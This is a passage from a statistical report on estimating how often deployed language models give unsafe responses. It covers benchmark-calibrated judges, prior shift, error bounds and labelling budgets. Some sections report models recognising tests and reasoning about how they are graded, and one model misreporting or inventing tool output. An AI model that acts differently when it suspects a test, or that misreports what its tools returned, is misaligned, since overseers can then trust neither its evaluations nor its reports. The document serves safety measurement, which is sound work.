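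Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the corrected estimates put it 33 points behind with Mistral Large as the judge (95% interval 19 to 49) and 22 points behind with Gemma 4 as the judge. The raw verdicts also put Gemma 3 behind, but by only about 12 points, so the correction made the comparison worse. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but left intervals about 100 points wide, because J was so low for Gemma 3.

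In mathematics the judges treated the two models more alike, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Fiedler derived the error formula for this situation and applied it to Gemma 3's estimated accuracy under Mistral Large. The formula predicted an error of −5.4 points. The actual error was −7.3, and sampling noise accounted for the difference.

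These results show that a judge's error rates can differ between models even when its instructions stay the same. They don't show how large the difference would be for safety judges, because these judges graded academic answers and their J was far below the 0.88 of the running example. Some of their apparent errors may also come from the set-up, since a model can reach the right option through poor reasoning.

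Much smaller differences in a judge's accuracy can also distort a safety estimate. Most answers in the biology test were correct, so the largest part of the error came from the 24-point gap in how often Mistral Large accepted correct answers. In safety traffic, most responses are safe, so the equivalent gap is in specificity, the rate at which the judge labels safe responses as safe. If a judge's specificity for two models differed by 0.24 points, a hundredth of the biology gap, an adjusted count with a J of 0.88 would be off by 0.27 points, nearly three times an unsafe rate of one in 1,000.

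A developer can avoid this problem by running the current model on the benchmark's prompts and paying to have its responses labelled, but the prompts will still differ from those in traffic.

### Prompts chosen because they are hard

For OpenAI's difficult prompts, which come from real use, Williams and colleagues report failure rates alongside traffic rates for four successive models. The figures for hate are:

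| Model | Unsafe on difficult prompts | Unsafe per 100,000 responses in traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | about 1,030 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | about 420 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | about 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 produced hateful content about equally often in traffic, but GPT-5.1 failed nearly three times as often on the benchmark. In other categories, the benchmark and traffic rates moved in opposite directions. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the failure rate for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the benchmark but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 in traffic. All four models passed every extremism prompt in the benchmark, yet each produced some extremist content in traffic.

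Post-stratification requires the prompts in each category to represent the real requests in that category, and prompts can fail to do this even when they come from real users. One possible reason is that developers work on the failures they know about, which would lower a new model's failure rate more on old difficult prompts than in general use.

Different unsafe rates in the benchmark and in traffic do not bias the adjusted count as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. But selecting hard prompts can change the error rates too. A prompt may be hard because the harmful request is inside a story or written in a code, and an unsafe answer to it may be harder to recognise than a plain one. A safe answer to a borderline request may also look more suspicious than a safe answer to an easy one. If the developer used the same judge to find the earlier failures, the kinds of failure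 it misses would rarely enter the benchmark, and the judge's sensitivity would look higher there than it is in traffic.

Which model is safest also depends on which prompts are used. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, studied this with HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests. They chose the model that looked safest on some of the data, then measured its rate of harmful responses on other data. That rate was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points above the lowest achievable when the data were split at random, but 4.5 to 11.3 points above it when the test categories were absent from the data used to choose the model.

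*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It measured similarity in two ways, with weighted word counts and with sentence embeddings.

| Prompts compared | Similarity by words | Similarity by embeddings |
|---|---|---|
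| Benchmark with benchmark | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to real queries. They also differed from real queries on two other statistical measures of distance.

This is weaker evidence against prior shift than it first appears. Harmful requests resemble each other more than they resemble requests for recipes, so the same gap would appear even if the benchmarks were perfect samples of the harmful requests in traffic. That would be consistent with prior shift, which allows the proportions of harmful and harmless material to differ. The study also compared prompts, while a quantifier uses features of responses. Kaur points out that LMSYS-Chat-1M consists of ordinary use, so the benchmarks could differ greatly from it and still be close to real attacks, as their makers intended. Testing that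 would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as they were from real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Two representative samples of the harmful requests in the same traffic should be much closer to each other than that, so at least one of the benchmarks is probably not representative.

### Refusals and ordinary answers

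On a benchmark of harmful requests, a well-behaved model's safe responses are mostly refusals. In traffic, most safe responses are ordinary help with things like code, recipes and homework. The judge's specificity on the benchmark is therefore largely the share of refusals it labels safe. Its specificity in traffic may differ, and the error formula shows how sensitive the estimate is to that difference.

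A judge may wrongly flag safe responses more often in traffic than in the benchmark, or less often. Refusals are short and often use the same few phrases, so a judge may almost never flag them. Suppose the benchmark's safe responses are mostly refusals, and the judge flags 0.1% of those but 0.5% of ordinary answers, some of which are crime fiction or frank medical advice. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the adjusted count will be about 0.4 points too high. If the benchmark's safe responses are instead careful partial answers to sensitive questions, which a judge is more likely to flag than a recipe, the adjusted count will be too low. This is why the estimates were negative in the earlier example of missing harmless requests.

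Even unlabelled traffic provides some information about a judge's specificity. When nearly all responses are safe, the judge's false-alarm rate (the share of safe responses it flags) can't be much higher than the share of all responses it flags. Williams and colleagues used separate graders for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In GPT-5.4's traffic, the self-harm grader flagged 3.7 responses per 100,000, so its false-alarm rate there was at most about 0.004%. The harassment grader's was at most about 0.06%.

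A benchmark of ordinary size cannot measure false-alarm rates that low. A single false alarm among 500 safe benchmark responses gives a rate of 0.2%, which is 54 times the share of traffic that the self-harm grader flagged, so the adjusted count would be negative. For graders this specific, a correction based on the benchmark could easily be worse than no correction.

Harmless prompts from existing test sets only partly solve the problem. XSTest, for example, tests whether models refuse harmless requests too often, so its 250 safe prompts are ones that a model might mistake for harmful. A judge may make more mistakes on the answers to these prompts than on answers to everyday traffic.

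### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect that it is being tested may behave differently than it does with real users. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2 by using separate instances of the model to examine its transcripts from traditional tests and from production. One instance judged whether each transcript came from a test. Others searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, or for what the researchers call metagaming, meaning reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

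| Measure | Traditional tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning says that this is a test (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. Its high detection rate shows that a model can recognise the tests when asked about them, but not that GPT-5.2 noticed while answering or that noticing changed its answers. The other two measures give more direct evidence of this, and in alignment tests the monitors also more often judged that reasoning about being tested had affected the model's decisions.

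The traditional tests covered scheming, cheating on tasks, coding, mathematics and research questions. None was a set of harmful requests like AdvBench, so the figures are only indirect evidence about content-safety benchmarks. Content-safety benchmarks may be at least as easy to recognise as tests, since few users ask for bomb-making instructions in one polished sentence.

A model that behaves more safely when it detects a test will bias post-stratified estimates, but not necessarily the adjusted count. Suppose a model responds unsafely half as often on the benchmark as it would to the same prompts in traffic, but its safe and unsafe responses each look the same in both settings. The benchmark's failure rate and any post-stratified estimate are then half what they should be. The adjusted count is unaffected because it doesn't use the benchmark's failure rate. It becomes biased only if detecting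 the test also changes the responses in ways that affect the judge's accuracy. For example, the model might refuse more explicitly on the benchmark than it would with a real user, which would make its safe responses easier to classify there than in traffic.

The experiment also measured how often a language model raises false alarms on real traffic, although its task was to detect tests, not unsafe responses. The detector recognised almost every test, but it also mistook 5.38% of real production conversations for tests. Many of these looked like tests because people were informally trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. If a safety judge had the same false-alarm rate and one in 1,000 responses were unsafe, its false alarms would outnumber the unsafe responses by more than 50 to one.

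### Long conversations and tools

Some unsafe behaviour can't occur in a benchmark of single questions. In GPT-5.4's traffic, Williams and colleagues found that the model misreported its tools' output or invented results from them in about 207 of every 100,000 responses, nearly twice the rate for disallowed sexual content. In another 35 per 100,000, it used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. A benchmark without tools has no examples of either behaviour, so it can't be used to estimate how often a judge would catch them.

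Sessions with agents that write software resemble a list of prompts even less. A typical session can include hundreds of tool calls, such as reading files or sending network requests, and unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. A benchmark whose tools always work would miss those cases. A judge trained on single exchanges may also overlook connections between messages in a long chat. For example, advice about medication doses may be safe in general but dangerous to a user who mentioned suicide 20 messages earlier.

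A small share of unusual traffic can noticeably change the estimate by changing the judge's specificity. Suppose 5% of responses come from sessions with tools, and the running example's judge flags 3% of the safe responses in those sessions instead of 2%. Overall specificity falls by only about 0.05 percentage points, but the adjusted count rises by about 0.06 points, more than half of an unsafe rate of 0.1%.

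Kaur argues more generally that, without an assumption connecting the benchmark to traffic, even a perfect score puts no upper limit on the unsafe rate in traffic, because all the failures could be on requests that the benchmark doesn't contain. Prior shift is such an assumption, but it can't connect tool use in traffic to a benchmark that has no examples of it.

### A changed definition of unsafe

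A benchmark's labels follow the rules that applied when the responses were labelled. If the developer later lowers the threshold for calling a response unsafe, some responses move from the safe class to the unsafe one even though their features stay the same. González and colleagues classify this as concept shift.

Suppose that 0.5% of traffic is unsafe under the old rules and another 1% breaks only the new ones. The running example's judge still applies the old rules, so it flags 2% of the newly unsafe responses, the same rate as for other responses that are safe under the old rules. It flags 2.44% of traffic in total, which gives an adjusted count of 0.5%, while the true rate under the new rules is 1.5%. In the error formula, the judge's sensitivity has fallen from 0.90 to 0.31. The estimate is still correct for the old definition, and it is impossible to tell from the unlabelled traffic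 that the definition has changed.

Changes to the automated grader have to be tracked as carefully as changes to the labelling rules. Williams and colleagues recomputed GPT-5's failure rates on the difficult prompts because OpenAI had changed its graders since publishing the model's safety report. Running a new grader on old responses is much cheaper than having people relabel them under new rules.

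## Checking the assumption and working with weaker ones

Unlabelled traffic can sometimes disprove the assumption of prior shift, but no amount of it can confirm the assumption. A developer who doubts it can label some traffic or use a weaker assumption, though a weaker assumption often gives a less precise answer.

### What unlabelled traffic can refute

Distribution-matching estimators find the mixture of the benchmark's unsafe and safe score distributions, f₁ and f₀, that best fits the traffic. A developer can also check whether that mixture fits well enough.

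| Score | Safe benchmark responses | Unsafe benchmark responses | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 4% | 86% |
| Middle | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| High | 2% | 90% | 2% |

Any mixture of the two benchmark columns has between 6% and 8% of responses in the middle band, but the traffic has 12%. No unsafe rate would produce that figure under prior shift, so the assumption fails for these scores. With 500 safe benchmark responses, chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap.

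The adjusted count gives no such warning. If the judge flags only high scores, the estimate is (0.02 − 0.02) / 0.88, or zero. If it flags middle scores too, the estimate is (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.86, or 4.7%. Either figure looks plausible alone. But under prior shift, every cut-off should give the same estimate apart from sampling error, and Tasche suggests treating a significant disagreement between classifiers as a sign that the assumption is wrong. Checking for such a disagreement with two cut-offs takes little extra work.

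Yes-or-no verdicts alone provide almost no way to test the assumption. For the judge in the running example, any flagged share between 2% and 90% fits some θ exactly. A failure of the assumption is visible only when the flagged share falls outside that range, which makes the adjusted count negative or greater than 1.

Vaz and colleagues turn the mixture check into a formal test. They measure the distance between the traffic scores and the closest mixture, using a measure such as the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In the table, the closest mixture has an unsafe rate of about 2.3% and leaves a gap of 2 percentage points. They then repeatedly simulate benchmark and traffic samples from the fitted mixture and recompute the distance to see how large a gap chance would produce. The p-value is the share of simulated distances at least as large as the observed one.

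When unsafe responses are rare, this test mostly checks whether safe responses score similarly in the benchmark and in traffic. If one traffic response in 1,000 is unsafe, even a complete change in how unsafe responses score would shift the share of responses in any score band by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to detect with a benchmark of ordinary size. However, the test is most sensitive to changes in how safe responses score, and those changes can distort the estimate most.

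### What unlabelled traffic cannot refute

In the running example, the judge flags 2.5% of traffic, and the adjusted count is 0.57% if specificity is 0.98. If specificity in traffic is instead 0.975 and every response is safe, the judge also flags 2.5%. Both cases produce the same data, so collecting another 10 million unlabelled responses would only make the estimate of 2.5% more precise. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. It differs from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

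Using scores doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier three-band version of the example, the traffic perfectly matched a mixture with θ = 0.57%. But the scores would look the same if all the traffic were safe and 0.65% of it scored above 0.9, rather than the benchmark's 0.2% for safe responses, with a similar small change in the middle band.

More generally, suppose that a fraction ε of the safe responses in traffic score just like the benchmark's unsafe ones, perhaps because they are crime fiction, and the rest score like its safe ones. The traffic is still a perfect mixture, but the weight on f₁ is

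θ + (1 − θ) ε.

If θ and ε are both 0.1%, the estimate is about twice the true rate, and the mixture test has nothing to detect.

In one simulation by Vaz and colleagues, the labelled scores follow bell curves centred on 0 for negative items and 2 for positive ones, and 60% of the target items are positive. In the extreme case, the scores of the negative target items are also centred on 2, so the target scores exactly match a population in which every item is positive. The mixture fits, but the estimate would be 100% instead of 60%.

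Without target labels, we still have to assume something about what stays fixed, whether we use the full text or a score. Chen and colleagues point out that even if the features have the same distribution in the source and target data, the target labels could be anything.

### Tests for label shift and monitors for drift

Several tests with similar names don't check whether prior shift holds. For example, the black-box shift detection of Lipton and colleagues assumes prior shift and compares a classifier's outputs on two datasets to test whether the label shares differ. On images of handwritten digits, the test had high power even for mild changes, though its power depends on how good the classifier is. A developer whose benchmark is half unsafe already knows that its unsafe rate differs from that of traffic, so they would learn nothing new from a positive result.

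The test is more useful for comparing one week's traffic with the next. If P(X | Y) is the same in both weeks, a change in the judge's outputs means the unsafe rate has changed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) gives the same condition for inferring a change in labels from a change in features. Without that condition, the change in outputs could have another cause, and Lipton and colleagues note that their test sometimes also detects covariate shift and concept shift.

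In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested monitors of this kind on four safety classifiers. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to 300 mostly harmful ones, such as paraphrased requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor raised an alarm when the latest 100 or 200 scores differed too much from a fixed reference set. In 86.8% of 800 runs, it raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matched stream without a switch. False-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

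An alarm in this experiment isn't evidence against prior shift, because switching from harmless to harmful prompts changes the class proportions, which prior shift allows. The change was also far larger than a typical change in an unsafe rate. In a simulation of smaller, sustained changes, the monitor had an 80% chance of detecting a change only once about 20% of prompts were altered. Two methods that accumulate small deviations over time lowered that threshold to 4%, which is still 40 times an unsafe rate of one in 1,000, and they took more than 900 prompts to detect the change.

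Ordinary variety in harmless prompts can also trigger alarms. When Leong drew harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, the monitor's false-alarm rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on a representative sample lowered it to 2.6%. A monitor calibrated only on a benchmark's safe material would probably raise many false alarms on real traffic.

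### Checking the judge on a small labelled sample

Labelling a few responses from traffic can distinguish between explanations of the flag rate that millions of unlabelled responses can't. If the adjusted count of 0.57% is right, about 20% of flagged responses are unsafe. If specificity is 0.975 and all traffic is safe, no flagged responses are unsafe. A developer who labels 20 randomly chosen flagged responses has about a 99% chance of finding at least one unsafe response in the first case and no chance in the second.

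Distinguishing closer alternatives takes more labels. With a specificity of 0.9775, the estimate would be about 0.28%, and about 10% of flagged responses would be unsafe. Labelling a few hundred flagged responses would distinguish this 10% from the 20% expected with a specificity of 0.98. It would also give a good estimate of specificity, because nearly all traffic is safe. For example, if 80% of flags are false alarms, the judge wrongly flags 2% of traffic, so its specificity is close to 0.98.

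Sensitivity is much harder to check, because the developer has to find unsafe responses that the judge passed. In the running example, only about one passed response in 1,700 is unsafe. A developer who labelled 1,000 passed responses would probably find one unsafe response or none, which would be little evidence of whether the judge catches 90% of unsafe responses or 60%.

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) introduces DetectShift, a set of tests for different types of shift that can be used even when labels from the target data are scarce. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes a test for labels that arrive one at a time, as when reviewers work through a sample. The developer specifies a correction in advance, perhaps based on a regulator's requirements or earlier experience, and the test compares it with the incoming labels. A favourable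 result shows that the correction is consistent with the data, but it doesn't measure the size of the shift.

A labelled sample can also miss small changes. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a system that sorts users' requests by intent and answers only when it is confident. They turned some of its confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests, so reweighting by features could not correct the problem. A monitor that labelled 5% of traffic detected a 2.5% change of this kind within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of runs.

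The labels can improve the estimate as well as check it. Vaz and colleagues average the benchmark-based estimate with the unsafe share in a random labelled sample from the target, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. When the two are about equally accurate, combining them cuts the error by about 30%. In the running example, an estimate from 1,000 random traffic labels would have a standard error of about 0.24 points, compared with 0.71 for the adjusted count. The labelled sample would therefore get about 90% of the weight, even before allowing for any violation of the prior shift assumption.

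### Keeping only the density ratio fixed

A weaker assumption than prior shift, which Tasche calls invariant density ratio, keeps only the ratio f₁/f₀ at each score fixed. The adjusted count can be wrong under this assumption, but maximum likelihood still converges on the right answer because it uses only the ratio. Suppose that in traffic the judge in the three-band example gives many more middle scores:

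| Score | Safe, benchmark | Safe, traffic | Unsafe, benchmark | Unsafe, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 80% | 40% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 10% | 51% |
| Below 0.5 | 98% | 90.8% | 10% | 9% |

The ratio in each band is the same in both places, apart from rounding. If 1% of traffic is unsafe, the judge flags about 10% of all traffic. The adjusted count is then 9.1%, while maximum likelihood gives 1%.

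This might suit traffic in which both safe and unsafe responses are more ambiguous than on the benchmark. It doesn't help if safe crime fiction gets the same scores as dangerous instructions, because more fiction lowers the ratio at those scores. Tasche also gives an example in which a slight change in the ratio makes maximum likelihood inconsistent.

Unlabelled traffic can almost never refute the weaker assumption, because whenever maximum likelihood gives a rate strictly between 0 and 1, some pair of distributions with the required ratio fits the traffic perfectly. For the traffic that failed the mixture test at the start of this section, maximum likelihood gives a rate of about 0.07%, and nothing in the scores contradicts that rate.

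The assumption can't be loosened much further. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) examines factorizable joint shift, in which the change from benchmark to traffic is the product of one factor that depends on the features and another that depends on the label. This allows an unknown constant to multiply the density ratio. The paper finds that unlabelled data then can't determine the class shares without further constraints.

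### Letting a few features change with the label

Sparse joint shift, which lets the label and a few features change together, is also a weaker assumption than prior shift. If category is the feature that changes, both the category mix and the unsafe rate within each category can differ between the benchmark and real traffic.

Chen and colleagues tried this on Covid-19 test records. In their labelled data, 40% of younger people and 40% of older people tested positive. They raised these rates to 50% and 80% respectively in the target data, then estimated how much a model's accuracy had changed. The true change was 15.5 percentage points. Their method gave an estimate of 16.7, compared with 26.3 from a method that assumes prior shift and 1.6 from one that assumes covariate shift.

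The advantage was smaller on real changes between US states or between years:

| Data | Sparse joint shift | Prior shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 2.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance | 1.7 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The figures are typical errors, in percentage points, in the estimated change in accuracy. They are for the version of the method designed for continuous features. When only the label shares changed, it did slightly worse than the method designed for prior shift. Its error also tended to grow as more features changed with the label.

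A developer who doesn't know which features changed has to search for them. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* points out inconsistencies in the published search algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* calls choosing suitable features an open problem. In safety data, category is an obvious candidate. But if language, conversation length and tool use change too, the remaining features may not contain enough information.

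### Assuming covariate shift

If covariate shift holds, the developer can average the judge's probabilities over the traffic, as Card and Smith propose for labels that readers assign to finished texts. The probabilities must reflect the whole text and be accurate on the kinds of text found in traffic.

The second condition is hard to meet when unsafe responses are rare. If the judge gives each ordinary recipe or spreadsheet formula a 0.1% chance of being unsafe when the true chance is 0.01%, the error adds nearly 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, making it nearly twice a true rate of one in 1,000. A benchmark with 500 safe responses is too small to show whether such low probabilities are right.

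Moreo describes recalibration methods for covariate shift that give more weight to labelled items resembling the target data. These methods can't do much for a benchmark with no ordinary requests, because it has no suitable items to reweight.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

A developer who doesn't know the exact error rates can often justify a range for them. In the running example, suppose that specificity in traffic is between 0.975 and 0.985 and sensitivity is still 0.90. The adjusted count then puts θ between (0.025 − 0.025) / 0.875 = 0 and (0.025 − 0.015) / 0.885 ≈ 1.1%.

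| Sensitivity in traffic | Specificity in traffic | Range for θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.57% |
| 0.90 | 0.975 to 0.985 | 0 to 1.1% |
| 0.45 to 0.90 | 0.975 to 0.985 | 0 to 2.3% |
| 0.90 | Unknown | 0 to 2.8% |
| At least 0.45 | Unknown | 0 to 5.6% |

The upper limits in the last two rows are the flagged share divided by the lowest possible sensitivity. They hold even if every flag is correct, so they need no assumption about specificity. A positive lower limit is harder to get, because the developer must show that specificity in traffic is above 0.975.

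These ranges cover uncertainty about the assumptions and treat the flagged share as exact. If the range for specificity comes from benchmark data, it should also allow for sampling error in that data.

*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) applies the same approach to early Covid-19 data, treating test accuracy as unknown and possibly changing. The bounds were still informative enough to contradict some of the bolder speculation about the epidemic at the time. The paper recommends starting from limits on sensitivity, which a developer also needs to set an upper limit on θ.

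The reference labels may also be wrong, for example when safety raters disagree. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) considers which pairs of sensitivity and specificity are possible together when an imperfect reference leaves both only partly known, and derives the narrowest possible bounds on prevalence. The method assumes that the people being screened resemble those in the study that measured the test's performance, so a developer would still have to account for differences between the benchmark and real traffic.

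The developer can use the benchmark's categories to choose the ranges. If the judge's error rates within each category carry over to traffic, its overall sensitivity there must lie between its lowest and highest category values, whatever the mix. In the earlier two-category example, sensitivity was 0.95 in A and 0.50 in B, specificity was 0.98 in both, and the judge flagged 10.04% of traffic. The bounds on the unsafe rate are therefore 0.0804 / 0.93 = 8.6% and 0.0804 / 0.48 = 16.8%. The true rate of 13% falls within them, while the pooled estimate was 9.6%. The developer doesn't need to know the category mix of traffic to calculate these bounds, but the benchmark has to include every category that occurs there.

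A sensitivity analysis can also start from a decision. Suppose a developer will withdraw the model if more than 1% of its responses are unsafe. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a flagged share of 2.5%, θ exceeds 1% only if specificity in traffic is above about 98.4%. With the flagged share fixed, a higher specificity means a higher unsafe rate, because fewer of the flags can be false alarms. The developer can check the specificity by labelling flagged responses. At a specificity of 98.4%, about 36% of flags would be correct, so finding that only 20% are correct would be evidence that θ is below the limit, as long as sensitivity is close to 0.90.

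## Why rare behaviour is hard to estimate

Even if prior shift holds exactly, so that changed error rates cause no systematic bias, the error in the adjusted count can be larger than the rate it estimates. In the running example, the estimate is 0.57% and its standard error is about 0.71 percentage points.

### The variance of the adjusted count

The adjusted count depends on the flagged share of traffic, the judge's specificity and its sensitivity, and each of these has its own sampling error. Write v for the flagged share, n for the number of traffic responses, and n₀ and n₁ for the numbers of safe and unsafe responses on the benchmark. With se and sp for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the variance of the estimate is approximately

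[ v(1 − v)/n + (1 − θ)² sp(1 − sp)/n₀ + θ² se(1 − se)/n₁ ] / J².

Lang and Reiczigel built a confidence interval on this formula in 2014, and Lee and colleagues derive it for language-model judges. They use the delta method, which calculates how much a small error in each input changes the result. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by 1/J points. The same error in specificity changes it by (1 − θ)/J points, and in sensitivity by only θ/J points. The formula squares each of these factors, multiplies it by the variance of the corresponding share, and adds the results.

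The J² appears because adjusting the count divides every error by J. If the running example's judge flagged 46% of unsafe responses instead of 90%, J would fall from 0.88 to 0.44 and the standard error would double.

| Source of error | Data | Standard error from this source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 10 million traffic responses | 0.006 points |
| Specificity | 500 safe benchmark responses | 0.707 points |
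| Sensitivity | 500 unsafe benchmark responses | 0.009 points |
| All three together | | 0.71 points |

Uncertainty in the specificity accounts for more than 99.9% of the estimate's variance, so labelling more unsafe responses would not noticeably narrow the interval. Lang and Reiczigel's interval, which adds a few imaginary observations to each sample to avoid extreme estimates, runs from 0% to 1.8%.

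Older methods can give a much narrower interval, here 0.56% to 0.58%, because they treat the judge's error rates as known. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested several intervals on about a million simulated surveys. The four traditional intervals contained the true prevalence far less often than the intended 95% of the time, while the Lang–Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian one performed as intended.

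Those simulations drew the true prevalence evenly from 0 to 100%, so very few of them involved rare conditions. In a paper on early Covid-19 surveys, Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2023) warn that when prevalence is low, all positive results may be false. Intervals that rely on large samples or on resampling the data may then be invalid. They propose intervals that are valid at any sample size.

### How many labels a rare rate needs

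To reduce the standard error in the running example to 0.1 percentage points, the developer would need about 25,000 labelled safe responses in the benchmark. The developer could instead label a random sample of n responses from traffic and use the fraction that are unsafe as the estimate. That estimate has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/n, so about 5,700 labels would give the same precision. If the specificity were 0.999 instead of 0.98, the benchmark would need only about 1,200 safe responses.

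A standard error of 0.1 percentage points is of little use if the rate is 0.01%. In the next table, the target standard error is instead a quarter of the true rate, assuming unlimited traffic verdicts and a well-measured sensitivity of 0.90.

| True unsafe rate | Labels on random traffic | Safe benchmark labels, specificity 0.98 | Safe benchmark labels, specificity 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 4,000 | 190 |
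| 0.1% | 16,000 | 400,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 40 million | 2 million |

When the rate of unsafe responses falls tenfold, keeping the same relative precision takes ten times as many labels with direct labelling, but a hundred times as many with the adjusted count. Both methods need a smaller absolute error, but for direct labelling this is partly offset because the count of unsafe responses in a random sample varies less when failures are rarer. The adjusted count also depends on the false alarm rate, and uncertainty about that rate doesn't shrink as failures become rarer. So for any fixed specificity below 1, direct labelling needs fewer labels once the rate of unsafe responses is low enough.

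Lee and colleagues calculate the unsafe rate below which direct counting is more precise than using a calibrated judge. They assume a developer draws a fixed number of responses at random from the target population, has people label them, and uses the labels either to calibrate the judge or to count failures directly. For the running example's judge, the threshold is about 2.9%. With a specificity of 0.999, it falls to about 0.14%. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the judge to beat direct counting at even one unsafe rate. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough to do so on the Chatbot Arena data, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier comparison task.

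The comparison is less one-sided if the developer can reuse the labels. A benchmark labelled once can be used to correct the judge's results every week, as long as the judge's error rates don't change, whereas a direct count needs new labels each time. Reuse also helps track changes, because the same error in the estimated specificity affects every week's estimate and cancels when one is subtracted from another. If the flagged share rose from 2.5% to 2.6% between two weeks of 10 million responses each, the estimated unsafe rate would rise by 0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.008 points. The developer could be confident that the rate had risen without knowing whether it was 0.2% or 1%.

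### Which responses to label

For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when

n₀ / n₁ = (1 − θ) √(sp(1 − sp)) / ( θ √(se(1 − se)) ).

In the running example, the ratio is about 82 safe responses for every unsafe one. Splitting 1,000 labels this way would lower the standard error from 0.71 to 0.51 points, but it would leave only 12 unsafe responses for estimating sensitivity. Using 900 safe and 100 unsafe responses gives a standard error of 0.53 points and leaves enough unsafe responses to check whether the judge catches them.

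Lee and colleagues give a similar rule that replaces θ with the flagged share. The two rules give similar results when the judge's errors are rare compared with unsafe responses, but here most flags are false alarms, and their rule gives about 17 safe responses per unsafe one. The difference matters little, since both rules put nearly all the labels on safe responses. Lee and colleagues suggest first estimating the error rates from a pilot of about ten responses of each type. For rare behaviour the pilot has to be much larger, because ten safe responses will usually produce no false alarms whether the judge's specificity is 0.98 or 0.999.

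Benchmarks built to produce failures are the opposite of what the rule recommends, because a quantifier needs mostly safe responses like those in traffic. The obvious way to get these is to label a random sample of traffic, but that sample already gives the developer a direct estimate of θ, which will be better than the corrected estimate when the rate is low. The benchmark's unsafe responses are still useful for measuring sensitivity, because a random sample of ordinary size would contain hardly any.

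### The false-positive floor

The false-positive floor is the share of responses that a judge would flag if all of them were safe. When the unsafe rate is well below this floor, nearly every flag is a false alarm.

Pinterest faces this problem when it uses a language model to measure how many views go to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of views are violations and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flags are false, so the measured rate is almost double the true one. Missed violations distort a low rate much less, so Pinterest tunes its prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping sensitivity above a set level.

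Its teams normally report the uncorrected rate, but use the adjusted count when the false-alarm rate exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate. Checking whether it does can require many labelled items. At a measured rate of 0.1%, the limit is 0.01%, and the labelling model would have to raise no false alarms on about 30,000 safe items to show with 95% confidence that it was below this limit. Dobi and colleagues are also suspicious of sudden rises, because labelling errors usually push a low rate upwards. When a rise triggers an alert, the system labels the same items again, and specialists review those with the most influence on the estimate before anyone accepts that violations have increased. The false alarms they find are usually borderline posts rather than clearly harmless ones.

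A detector can rank cases well and still raise mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.879 for one detector of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. When 2% of the agents' runs are attacks, only 7.6% of the detector's alerts are correct, and when 0.1% are attacks, only 0.4% are correct. The share of correct alerts also depends on what the safe runs look like. At the 2% rate, it would be 11.7% if all the safe runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% if they were all chosen to look suspicious.

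Reviewer errors also limit how low a rate direct labelling can measure. If human reviewers wrongly call one safe response in 1,000 unsafe, a true rate of 0.1% will appear as about 0.2%, however many responses they label. To catch these errors, a second reviewer can recheck every response the first called unsafe, which adds little work when the rate is low.

### A judge that flags nothing

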